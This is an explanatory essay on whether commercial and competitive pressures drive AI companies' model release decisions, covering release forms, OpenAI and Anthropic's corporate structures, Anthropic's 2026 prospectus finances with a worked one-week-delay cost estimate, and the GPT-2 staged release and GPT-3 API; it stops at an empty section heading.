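# Profit and the public release of powerful AI models

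## Ways of releasing a model, how AI companies are paid, and what counts as a profit motive

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and then write their own, including letters, essays and software. A few companies build the most capable ones, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For each model, they must decide whether to let outsiders use it and, if so, which ones, when and on what terms. Critics say the companies make these decisions for money or out of fear of one another, and are less cautious as a result. The companies often answer that they release models early to learn how to make them safe.

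The best-known case is ChatGPT. In mid-November 2022, staff at OpenAI, which had begun as a nonprofit research laboratory, learned that they had two weeks to release a chatbot to the public. They launched it thirteen days later. According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a reprint of a New York Times article from February 2023, some executives feared that rivals would release chatbots first and also wanted users' feedback for the next model. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave CNBC a different account. According to OODA Loop's summary, he said the executives spent a whole meeting unsure whether the chatbot was worth their time, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, favoured "just trying it". Willison (2025) quotes a third account, from Forbes, in which OpenAI had shelved the chatbot and returned to it when more specialised tools failed to catch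 on with its own staff.

ChatGPT was free and had no advertising when it launched. About two months later, OpenAI had a $10 billion deal with Microsoft and announced a paid version. Whether money drove the release depends partly on disputed facts and partly on what "release", "money" and "drove" mean.

### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can access to systems whose every component anyone can download. More open release lets outsiders study and adapt a system more freely, but gives the developer less control over what they do with it. Five forms of release matter most for questions about money.

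| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer earns | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | No fees, but faster research and cheaper software | Everything |
| Limited release | Customers or partners it has chosen | Fees, partnerships, feedback | Access, one customer at a time |
| API (a paid connection to a model that stays on the developer's computers) | Other companies' software | A charge for each use | Access; it can also change or retire the model |
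| General release | Anyone who signs up or pays | Subscriptions, advertising, a large body of users | The same, though withdrawal angers many more people |
| Open weights (publication of the model's trained parameters) | Anyone with the hardware | No fee from people who run it themselves; indirectly, adoption and paid hosting | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

These forms of release overlap. A developer can open an API to a few firms or to any paying customer. It can also carry out any form of release gradually, starting with a smaller model or fewer users, which is called staged release.

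Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that keeping a model for internal use can be a commercial decision. A model that only employees can use may still write code, analyse experiments and help to design its successor, often with fewer safeguards than the public version. Outsiders can't see this happening, because no customers or journalists are using the model. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 researchers, who were asked what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant described a company that trains a large model but doesn't sell it, because running it for customers is uneconomic and rivals could copy its abilities by distillation (training a cheaper model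 on its outputs). The company then distils the model itself and sells the cheaper versions. The sample is small, but this reasoning doesn't depend on how many researchers share it, and it suggests that a company may lose no profit by holding a model back.

With an API or a chatbot, the developer keeps the model on its own machines, so it can track users, limit their use and cut them off. That control depends on the developer's security. Solaiman gives the example of Stability AI, which meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights twelve days in. Switching a model off also cannot undo the effect of its launch on competitors. Google, for example, declared a "code red" over OpenAI's ChatGPT and sped up its own products.

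Releasing a model's weights openly is the extreme case. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. After release, the developer can no longer monitor use or roll the model back, users can remove the safeguards, and a repaired version reaches only those who choose to install it. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights, which makes this admission somewhat more credible. The framework also lists benefits of openness, including independent checking of developers' claims and the ability to run a model where sensitive data must stay on the premises.

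### How the developers are paid

A subscription is the simplest arrangement. OpenAI charged $20 a month for its first paid version of ChatGPT, to offset the cost of running it. Because the fee is flat, a heavy user can cost more than they pay. Charging per use avoids this problem because the customer pays for each token, a small unit of text. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay this way, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. OpenAI has also begun to test advertising and expects $2.5 billion from it in 2026, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*.

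Customers do not cover the whole cost. The Outlook Business article put OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 at $25 billion, with no positive cash flow until 2029. Yet in April 2026 investors put $122 billion into the company at a valuation of $852 billion, and AP (2026) reported that in June OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork that would let it sell shares to the public. Investors who pay such prices are buying a share of future income, and a new model that people want to use is good evidence that the company will earn it.

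Cloud partners sell developers computing power and also own part of them. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud over the next seven to ten years. Such a partner has its own reason to favor releases. Each request to the model runs on machines the partner rents out, so it earns money when people use the model, whether or not the developer does.

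Suppliers of chips and money have real leverage over a frontier developer because they could take both to a rival. This leverage affects the company's overall prospects, but it does not force the company to maximise profit with every release. The developer still has a good deal of freedom over, for example, whether to release a particular model in March or June.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic are organised

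OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, which a nonprofit could not raise. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that investors' returns came second to its mission, which was that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human intellect) should benefit all of humanity. It also said it was working on "new AI technologies, not commercial products" and hoped to settle how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI. By 2020 it had a commercial API.

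OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was high. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, and if its limit was 100 times that sum, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports, it could have collected $100 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit. Investors still wanted the cap removed. Those who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 did so on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more ordinary company with uncapped shares.

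It did so in October 2025, and the business is now OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26%, Microsoft owns roughly 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The foundation appoints the whole board. Fortune (2025) described the right to issue ordinary shares as critical to raising the billions OpenAI still needed. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that under the new form "mission and commercial success advance together". That may be so, but it makes motives harder to judge from outside, because the foundation's charitable funds now rise with the value of the company. Any release that makes money is therefore, at least on paper, good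 for the mission too.

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over these changes and accused Altman of stealing a charity. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers produced old messages to show that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm as the way to attract large investments (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). The court soon dismissed the suit.

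Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and it too is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, a majority of the board is elected by a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A single share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Anthropic says the founders have this power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*). A columnist objected in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that everyone else must trust them.

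NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted that Anthropic also tells investors its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this lowers its share price. The law allows this but does not require it, since the board of a public benefit corporation decides how to weigh the interests involved. Corporate form therefore determines who makes a release decision without determining the outcome.

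### Four motives that look alike

People who say that a company released a model "for profit" may mean different things. The company may want to earn money from the model, or to raise capital for research by demonstrating the model to investors. It may want to avoid losing users, engineers or prestige to a rival. Or its founders may believe that only a leading company can carry out their mission, and so feel a duty to stay ahead.

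Earning money and raising capital both count here as profit motives, because both aim to increase the company's revenue or value, even if the founders mean to spend every dollar on research. Competitive pressure is separate, since two nonprofits racing each other would also face it.

Most releases serve several of these aims at once, so an observer can learn very little about a company's motives from a successful launch. Cases in which the motives recommend different actions are more useful. A company that cares only about earnings will not release a model that can never cover its costs, whereas one that is courting investors might. Rivalry is visible when a company moves a launch date because a competitor has moved its own. A mission should sometimes cost a company money. In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation, even if investors got nothing, to avoid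 a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. If a company's mission never costs it money, the founders may still be sincere, but an outsider has no reason to prefer that explanation to the commercial one. A company's mission and its commercial interest can also become the same. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the business will lose to its rivals unless its models speed up the building of their successors.

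A company that loses money on every user can still be acting for profit. Suppose a user costs *c* to serve, pays *r*, and adds *v* to the company's later income or to what investors will pay for a stake in it. The release makes commercial sense whenever *r* + *v* is greater than *c*, even if *r* is zero, as it was for ChatGPT at launch. Altman put the cost of an average conversation at "single-digit cents", and on that basis the New York Times article put the total at millions of dollars a week. At an illustrative $5 million a week, a year would cost $260 million, less than 3% of the Microsoft deal.

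This arithmetic shows that free access and a profit motive are compatible, but not that OpenAI launched ChatGPT to get the deal. A payoff counts as a motive only if someone expected it. According to the same article, the chatbot's success astonished the company, and some employees had expected it to bore people.

### What "driven by" can mean

Some people claim that a model would not have been released without money. This is true of almost every frontier model, since nobody could have trained one without investors, so it does little to explain any single release decision.

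A stronger claim, and the more serious accusation, is that money or rivalry was sufficient to bring about the release, whatever the safety tests had found. The cases that bear on this claim are those where a company could have waited and still got the money.

The pressure may instead have determined only the timing. In the New York Times account, OpenAI was already planning to release GPT-4, along with a few chatbots, in early 2023, so fear of rivals brought forward a release that was coming anyway. But if the event to be explained is the release of a chatbot built on an older model, the fear starts to look necessary, because the original plan did not include that product. Even a change in timing can matter a great deal, because a few weeks may be all the time there was for testing.

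Four questions help to tell these apart in any given release.

1. What fixed the date? It might be the end of a test, a funding round, a conference or a rival's announcement. If the date moved, whatever moved it is a better guide than the reasons people gave for having a launch at all.
2. What money did the company gain or give up? This includes investment and valuation as well as sales, and for a model held back it includes the value of using it internally.
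3. Did the company shorten, skip or wait for a safety step? Speed alone proves little if the tests were complete, and a delay proves little if the company was short of computing power.
4. Do documents from the time match the reason that people gave later? Altman's posts on the day of the ChatGPT launch, which Willison reproduces, call it "an early demo" and "very much a research release". That fits the wish for feedback. But a launch announcement is the last place where an executive would admit to worrying about competitors, so private messages and sworn testimony count for more.

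## What a new model earns: the evidence of Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

Outsiders usually have to guess how much money a company gives up by holding a model back, but Anthropic's accounts allow a better estimate. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and on 2 November it filed an amendment with results up to the end of September.

Delaying a model's release by a week can use up part of the short period in which it earns most, while saving the developer almost nothing. The developer has already paid to train the model, and it owes money for computing capacity it booked long before, whether or not anyone uses it. The model earns most while it is among the best available, since customers who pay by use can switch to a better one at any time. When rivals catch up, the price falls.

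### Revenue and the newest models

Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the quarterly figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile that draws on the amended filing.

| Period | Revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9 times the year before |
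| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 12 times the year before |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | More than all of 2025 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | Up 144% on the quarter |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Up 47% on the quarter |

Little of this money is certain to come in again. *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that 83% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. Sacra puts the share for the first nine months at 79%, which implies about 75% in the third quarter. Subscriptions supply the rest. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) notes that many customers have no long contract and could cut their spending at any time. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue,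 less than Anthropic's revenue in the previous three months.

Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none accounted for more than 10%. Sacra notes that companies often use both Claude and OpenAI's models, and shift work between them as each new release changes which is better at a given task.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1* (OnlyCFO, 2026), model versions released between 1 April and 30 September 2026 accounted for over 80% of revenue in the third quarter of that year.

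This changes how to read the company's profit margins. Like most software companies, Anthropic books development as research, separately from the cost of serving customers. But an ordinary software company can sell a product for years, while Anthropic seems to need new models every few months to keep its sales. To illustrate the difference, the newsletter OnlyCFO counts half of Anthropic's research spending as a cost of sales, which leaves a gross margin of about 55.5% for the first half of 2026. The newsletter admits that the choice of half is arbitrary. Still, the exercise shows that training is closer to a running cost than to a one-off investment.

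Strictly speaking, a release date should depend on how quickly the finished model loses value, not on the money already spent on training, which the company cannot get back either way.

When a customer moves from one version of Claude to the next, all of that customer's spending counts as income from the new version, including the part that the old one would have earned anyway. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how much revenue Anthropic would have lost without the new versions.

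### How long a new model can command a high price

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued in June 2026 that a new model sells at a high price for only a short period. If so, a company that misses part of that period cannot simply make up the lost revenue later.

How much a company loses by delaying a model depends on what ends the period when it can charge a high price. If a model earns well for six months from its launch, whenever that is, a week's delay only postpones the income, and the company loses a week's interest on it. Recent models earned about $13.6 billion in the third quarter (80% of $16.96 billion). At 8.5% a year, roughly the yield that thezvi gives for Anthropic's junior debt, a week's interest on that sum is about $22 million. But if the period ends when a rival launches something better, delay doesn't change the end date, so each week of delay removes a week of sales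 at the high price.

Prices have fallen fast. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data in which the price of processing text with AI fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed in the lead for long.

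But customers pay more for the best models. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1, its model for the most demanding work, against $4 for Opus 5.5 and $2 for Sonnet 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

Lower prices can also increase usage. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion over the same period. Anthropic also told investors that after it cut the price of a model launched in November 2025, quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132%. The Irish Times column, a Financial Times piece, questions how relevant an example nearly a year old is to a market in which cheap models have improved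 so quickly. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan argues that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its present pace. Even then, a developer could lose revenue if its customers switched to competitors.

### Computing capacity that must be paid for anyway

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that developers have to book much of their computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use. By the November amendment, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion. Roughly half falls due before 2031 and nearly all of the rest by 2045.

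Some of this is avoidable. For example, Anthropic can cancel a deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice. But on top of its $110 billion commitment to Amazon, it owes $111 billion to Google and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing, which thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal. Yeni Şafak counts at least $417 billion in firm commitments made since late 2025.

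Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $1.34 billion a week. Its total revenue in the third quarter was about $1.29 billion a week, so it must increase its revenue or spend its savings to meet these payments.

Booking too little capacity is also expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes the change mainly to $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme.

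Anthropic owes the same sum under these contracts whenever it releases a model, so a delay saves it little. A shop that sells less can order less stock, but a developer still pays for idle chips, so most of the revenue it loses is lost profit. Anthropic can offset part of this loss because it manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive. It can give capacity that customers aren't using to its own researchers, so a delay may help it build the next model.

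### A worked example: one week's delay

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready and waits one more week to release it. The starting point is what its recent models already earn, which was about $1.03 billion a week in the third quarter. That figure assumes they brought in exactly 80% of the quarter's revenue (the filing gives only "over 80%"), spread evenly over its 92 days.

Anthropic would not lose that whole sum, because its existing models would stay on sale. It would lose the extra revenue the new model would have brought in that week, plus the revenue from any customers who left because of the delay. The calculation below relies on these assumptions, and the filing supports only the first.

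- Recent models earn $1.03 billion a week, and this would stay level without a new release.
- The new model would at once raise that income by 10%.
- A share *s* of the spending on recent models moves to a rival at the end of that week, because of the delay, and comes back after *n* weeks. It would have stayed if the new model had been on time.
- Anthropic saves nothing on computing, and gains nothing by using the capacity for research.

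The loss from the week is then $1.03 billion × (0.1 + 1.1 × *s* × *n*). The factor of 1.1 is included because the customers who leave would otherwise have used the new model and spent 10% more.

| What customers do | *s* | *n* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keep using the older model | 0 | 0 | $0.10 billion |
| A few leave for a quarter | 5% | 13 weeks | $0.84 billion |
| Many leave for half a year | 20% | 26 weeks | $5.99 billion |

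A week of waiting costs over fifty times as much in the last row as in the first. A share of 20% roughly matches the case where the five largest customers all leave, since they supplied about 21% of revenue in the third quarter.

The bad outcome can dominate the decision even if it is unlikely. With a one-in-ten chance of the last row and a nine-in-ten chance of the first, the expected loss is about $690 million, nearly seven times the loss when everyone stays.

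Opinions differ on which row is closest to the truth. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a June analyst's note for the data firm PitchBook, argues that the cost of switching outlasts any one model's lead on benchmarks, so a company that has built its software and its staff's habits around Claude will not rebuild them over a few points on a test. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Rogers was talking about customers leaving over price, though, not over a late release.

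The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test. thezvi thinks Anthropic's models fell behind OpenAI's in practical quality over those months, and that users disliked several versions of Opus. By Henry Blodget's calculation, Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, but revenue for the quarter rose 47%. Customers evidently did not leave in large numbers, which counts against the last row, but Anthropic may have lost much growth. The evidence is weak because summer is a slow season and price cuts came at the same time.

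A longer delay is probably worse per week than the table suggests, because a rival may well launch nothing in any single week but will almost certainly launch something within three months.

The example also separates the profit motive from competitive pressure. In the first row the company has no rival, and a week of extra testing costs it about $100 million. Nearly all of the further loss in the other rows comes from customers being able to switch to a rival. If every leading developer waited for the same week, those rows would no longer apply. This may be why, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic is willing to slow development only if the whole industry does.

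### What the company could afford

None of these losses would have threatened Anthropic's survival. At the end of June 2026 it held $131.7 billion, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The worst case in the table would use less than 5% of that money. Six months of interest, more than $1 billion, would cover over a third of the weekly loss in the mildest case. The reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year does not change this, since $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge caused by the rise in Anthropic's own valuation.

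Anthropic's reserves would cover the next twelve months of computing commitments almost twice over, but less than a third of what falls due before 2031. Understanding AI argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. So it could afford to release one model a month late, but not every model if customers left as a result. People inside the company may reasonably fear repeated delays when deciding whether to delay one model, and that fear can make a single delay seem more dangerous than it is.

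### Reading a prospectus as evidence

Anthropic also warned investors, Yeni Şafak reports, that the limits it accepts for the sake of safety might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought safety and profit could conflict, but not how often they have or which took priority. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a prospectus omits, while including one does the company little harm, and 94 of the filing's 335 pages list risks. The filing does disclose that Anthropic delayed training one powerful model over security concerns, so the possibility of conflict was not purely theoretical.

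According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. Strictly enforcing those rules would cost the company substantial revenue. It is unclear how much of that loss would come from preventing dangerous use, because a customer can breach commercial terms without endangering anyone.

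Anthropic's accounts are a poor guide to Google's or Meta's motives. Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, whereas Google and Meta have large advertising businesses that would carry on if a model came out late. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also reports that Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power and resells Claude. If customers choose Claude because it is better than Google's own model, Google therefore still receives some of the money they spend.

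## GPT-2 and GPT-3: from staged release to a paid service, 2019–2020

In 2019 OpenAI held back its best language model, GPT-2, for nine months. It lost no sales because it had nothing to sell, whereas a week's delay might cost Anthropic $100 million or more in 2026. By the summer of 2020 OpenAI was turning its next model, GPT-3, into a paid service. It cited the danger of misuse for both decisions. Both models were very weak by the standards of 2026. GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, and today's free chatbots far outperform GPT-3.

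### Nine months of staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given a few opening lines, GPT-2 would continue in the same style. OpenAI published only a small version with 124 million parameters, while the full model had 1.5 billion. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could build a copy, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion about when to publish such systems.

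In May it adopted the name "staged release" for what became a series of four publications.

| Published in 2019 | Parameters | Average credibility score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not surveyed |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, published in OpenAI's full report on the staged release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Each model wrote news stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4, and the researchers combined the three ratings. A score of 6.91 means an average rating of almost 3 out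 of 4. Many readers could not follow the logic, and one complained of a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars, but nobody said they thought a machine had written the story they read. Because every story was based on the same article, the survey did not test how readers would react to other subjects.

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said that this made it more inclined to publish the largest. That is a fair argument for releasing the largest model once the second-largest was public. But the bigger gain in credibility had come with the second-largest model, which OpenAI had already released in August. In its post about that release, OpenAI cited an earlier Cornell test in which 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had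 picked out the better GPT-2 samples for that test. OpenAI said such findings made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. If a developer compares each model only with the one before, small increases can add up to a large one that the developer never approved as a whole.

Detecting GPT-2's text was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its best detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% or more. Such high accuracy is needed because most text online is written by people. If 100 posts in every 10,000 come from a machine, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will flag 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so about five out of six accusations will be false. At 99.9%, it will flag about 100 machine posts and only 10 human ones. Further training on a particular kind of text also made the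 model harder to detect. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%.

Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse by watching forums and websites known for spreading disinformation. They found some talk of using GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building anything with it. Most of the people discussing it understood little of the technology, and the researchers thought press coverage of the launch had attracted them. The researchers could not rule out secret work by governments or skilled criminals. A team at the Middlebury Institute, a partner in the project, showed that misuse was possible in principle by training GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements and getting it to produce propaganda consistent with each.

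OpenAI gave Middlebury, Cornell and two other universities early access to the larger GPT-2 models. The licences were free, so OpenAI earned nothing directly from this limited release. They barred commercial use and let OpenAI block a publication only on safety grounds.

The dates do not suggest a race either. OpenAI had promised in February to revisit its strategy after six months, and the August release came on schedule. Other groups' progress affected its thinking mainly by making secrecy less useful. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had published larger models. OpenAI still completed its staged release as an example for other developers.

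### Caution or publicity

Headlines called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, though OpenAI's announcement did not. The phrase returned in 2026 when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. But OpenAI had contributed to the GPT-2 headlines. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, it briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo. Its email combined news of GPT-2 with worries about text generators in general, so many readers concluded that GPT-2 was known to be dangerous. Matt Gardner, a researcher in the field, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researchers he knew of had. Another researcher, Anima Anandkumar, accused OpenAI of using danger as clickbait.

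Zachary Lipton, whose post Zeus News reproduces, thought OpenAI's staff might be sincerely worried but saw no point in holding back the model. He argued that the work was good but ordinary, and that any of "tens of equally strong" laboratories could be expected to produce something similar within a month or two. Lipton was right that others could do it, but as of August nobody had publicly released a model of that size. The delay may therefore have gained some time, though there is little sign that anyone would have misused the model in the meantime.

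Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student who had interned at OpenAI, set out the financial reasons to doubt its motives in *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). OpenAI was a nonprofit, and publicity probably brought in donations. Within a month of announcing GPT-2, it had created a capped-profit arm to attract investors, which made public attention even more valuable. Lowe acknowledged that outsiders couldn't rule out influence and money as the main motive. Lowe believed OpenAI, partly from knowing the people involved, and thought the question of when to withhold research deserved an answer even if greed had prompted OpenAI to raise it.

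The publicity theory explains the advance briefings well but the nine months that followed less well, since a stunt would have ended once the stories had run. However, the follow-up required little of OpenAI, and a reputation for responsibility is also valuable to a company that needs investors, so the episode does not settle whether the theory is correct.

Some people defended OpenAI's caution without claiming that GPT-2 was dangerous. They thought a weak model was a good one to practise on, because a mistake would do little harm. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours building a copy of GPT-2 with free computing from Google, and announced a plan to publish it. Leahy dropped the plan after long conversations with OpenAI's staff and other researchers. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* argues that somebody will eventually build something truly dangerous,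 and that by then researchers must be able to delay a release without ridicule or loss of standing. Leahy named pressures against such delays, including careers that depend on publishing first and companies' fear of losing market share.

Leahy gave up little by withholding the copy, which turned out to be weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had published. He acknowledged this in an *Addendum* but thought that publishing it would still undermine the message. Other developers followed OpenAI's example in 2019, giving up at least some visibility. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and the software company Hugging Face kept some models private.

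OpenAI later became less attached to the precedent, and in *How we think about safety and alignment* it described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" that came from the old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and had since left the company, denied this. He said the belief had played no part, and that the gradual release had been an early form of the company's present policy of learning from each release. He worried that OpenAI's new account would put the burden of proof on people who want to wait. The documents of 2019 support Brundage. They discuss fake news, spam and the likelihood of copying, and the stated purpose of the stages was to let people study each model before the next one came out.

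### GPT-3 as a product

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI offered it through an API, without publishing the weights. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, reported that the API was the organisation's first commercial product. It began as a private test that developers had to apply to join. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the test was free for two months.

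OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of publishing it. The first was that the income would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The second was that such a large model was too expensive for most organisations to run, so selling access would let smaller businesses use it. The third was that OpenAI could cut off harmful users.

The second reason explains why OpenAI would offer an API, but not why it kept the weights private, since it could have offered an API and released the weights too. Other cloud companies would then have run the same model and competed on price, giving small firms a choice of suppliers. That competition would have reduced OpenAI's income, and releasing the weights would have ended its control over misuse, so the case for keeping them private depends on the first and third reasons.

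On paper, OpenAI had real control over how its API was used. Every application had to pass a review before going live, in which OpenAI asked how risky it was, who would use it and how its makers would deal with abuse. OpenAI was most suspicious, with reason, of products that let anyone produce large amounts of text on any subject. In November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had called a public API for producing text at scale "a substantial threat", because an easy tool helps unskilled people to do harm. Seven months later OpenAI was running its own API. The review process was its answer to that warning, but its effectiveness depended on the reviewers' willingness to turn customers away.

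In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. OpenAI (2020) said that the deal would not affect API customers and presented it as part of the partnership the companies had announced in 2019. Microsoft was by then more than an investor, having unveiled in May a supercomputer built, as TechTalks quotes it, "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". Of the three reasons for the API, only income plainly applies to the licence. The licence gave small firms nothing new, and it added a second company whose uses of the model somebody would have to police. OpenAI may still have cared about misuse, since Microsoft is easier to hold to a contract than an anonymous user with a downloaded copy.

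### One choice, two motives

An API brings in money and keeps the developer in control, so a company would prefer it to open weights whether it cared about profit, preventing misuse, or any mix of the two. OpenAI's choice of an API therefore doesn't show how much each motive mattered. OpenAI candidly listed money first among its reasons, but that order is only slightly better evidence.

Shevlane's doctoral study *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, treats the API as a way of governing a technology and discusses the cost of computing as a "moat". If few others can afford to build a model like GPT-3, there are both fewer people who could misuse a copy and fewer competitors.

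OpenAI could have kept GPT-3 for internal use, which would have prevented misuse by outsiders but earned nothing. Offering the API shows that it had aims besides control, which by its own account included learning from real use and spreading the benefits. It could also have sold access to anyone with a credit card. Instead it kept tens of thousands of applicants waiting and reviewed each product. It seems to have given up revenue for safety, but a young service short of staff and computing capacity would also have a queue.

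Refusals would be better evidence, if OpenAI published them with the sums involved. Turning away a spammer is good business as well as good conduct, because a scandal could cost more than the spammer would ever pay. But if OpenAI refused many customers who would have paid well and whose misuse would probably never have become public, safety was costing it money. If it instead turned away harmless uses because they brought in nothing, that would point to profit. Its academic programme could have been such a test, as OpenAI said it was starting with "a very limited number" of researchers. However, it gave priority to work on fairness and representation, which a company looking for future customers would be unlikely to choose.

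The GPT-2 release suggests another way to test why OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full after it had found no strong evidence of misuse and others had published larger models. If OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights because of the danger of misuse, that reason should have weakened in the same way as comparable models became freely available. A commercial reason would have lasted as long as customers kept paying.

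## ChatGPT and the Claude that was held back, 2022–2023

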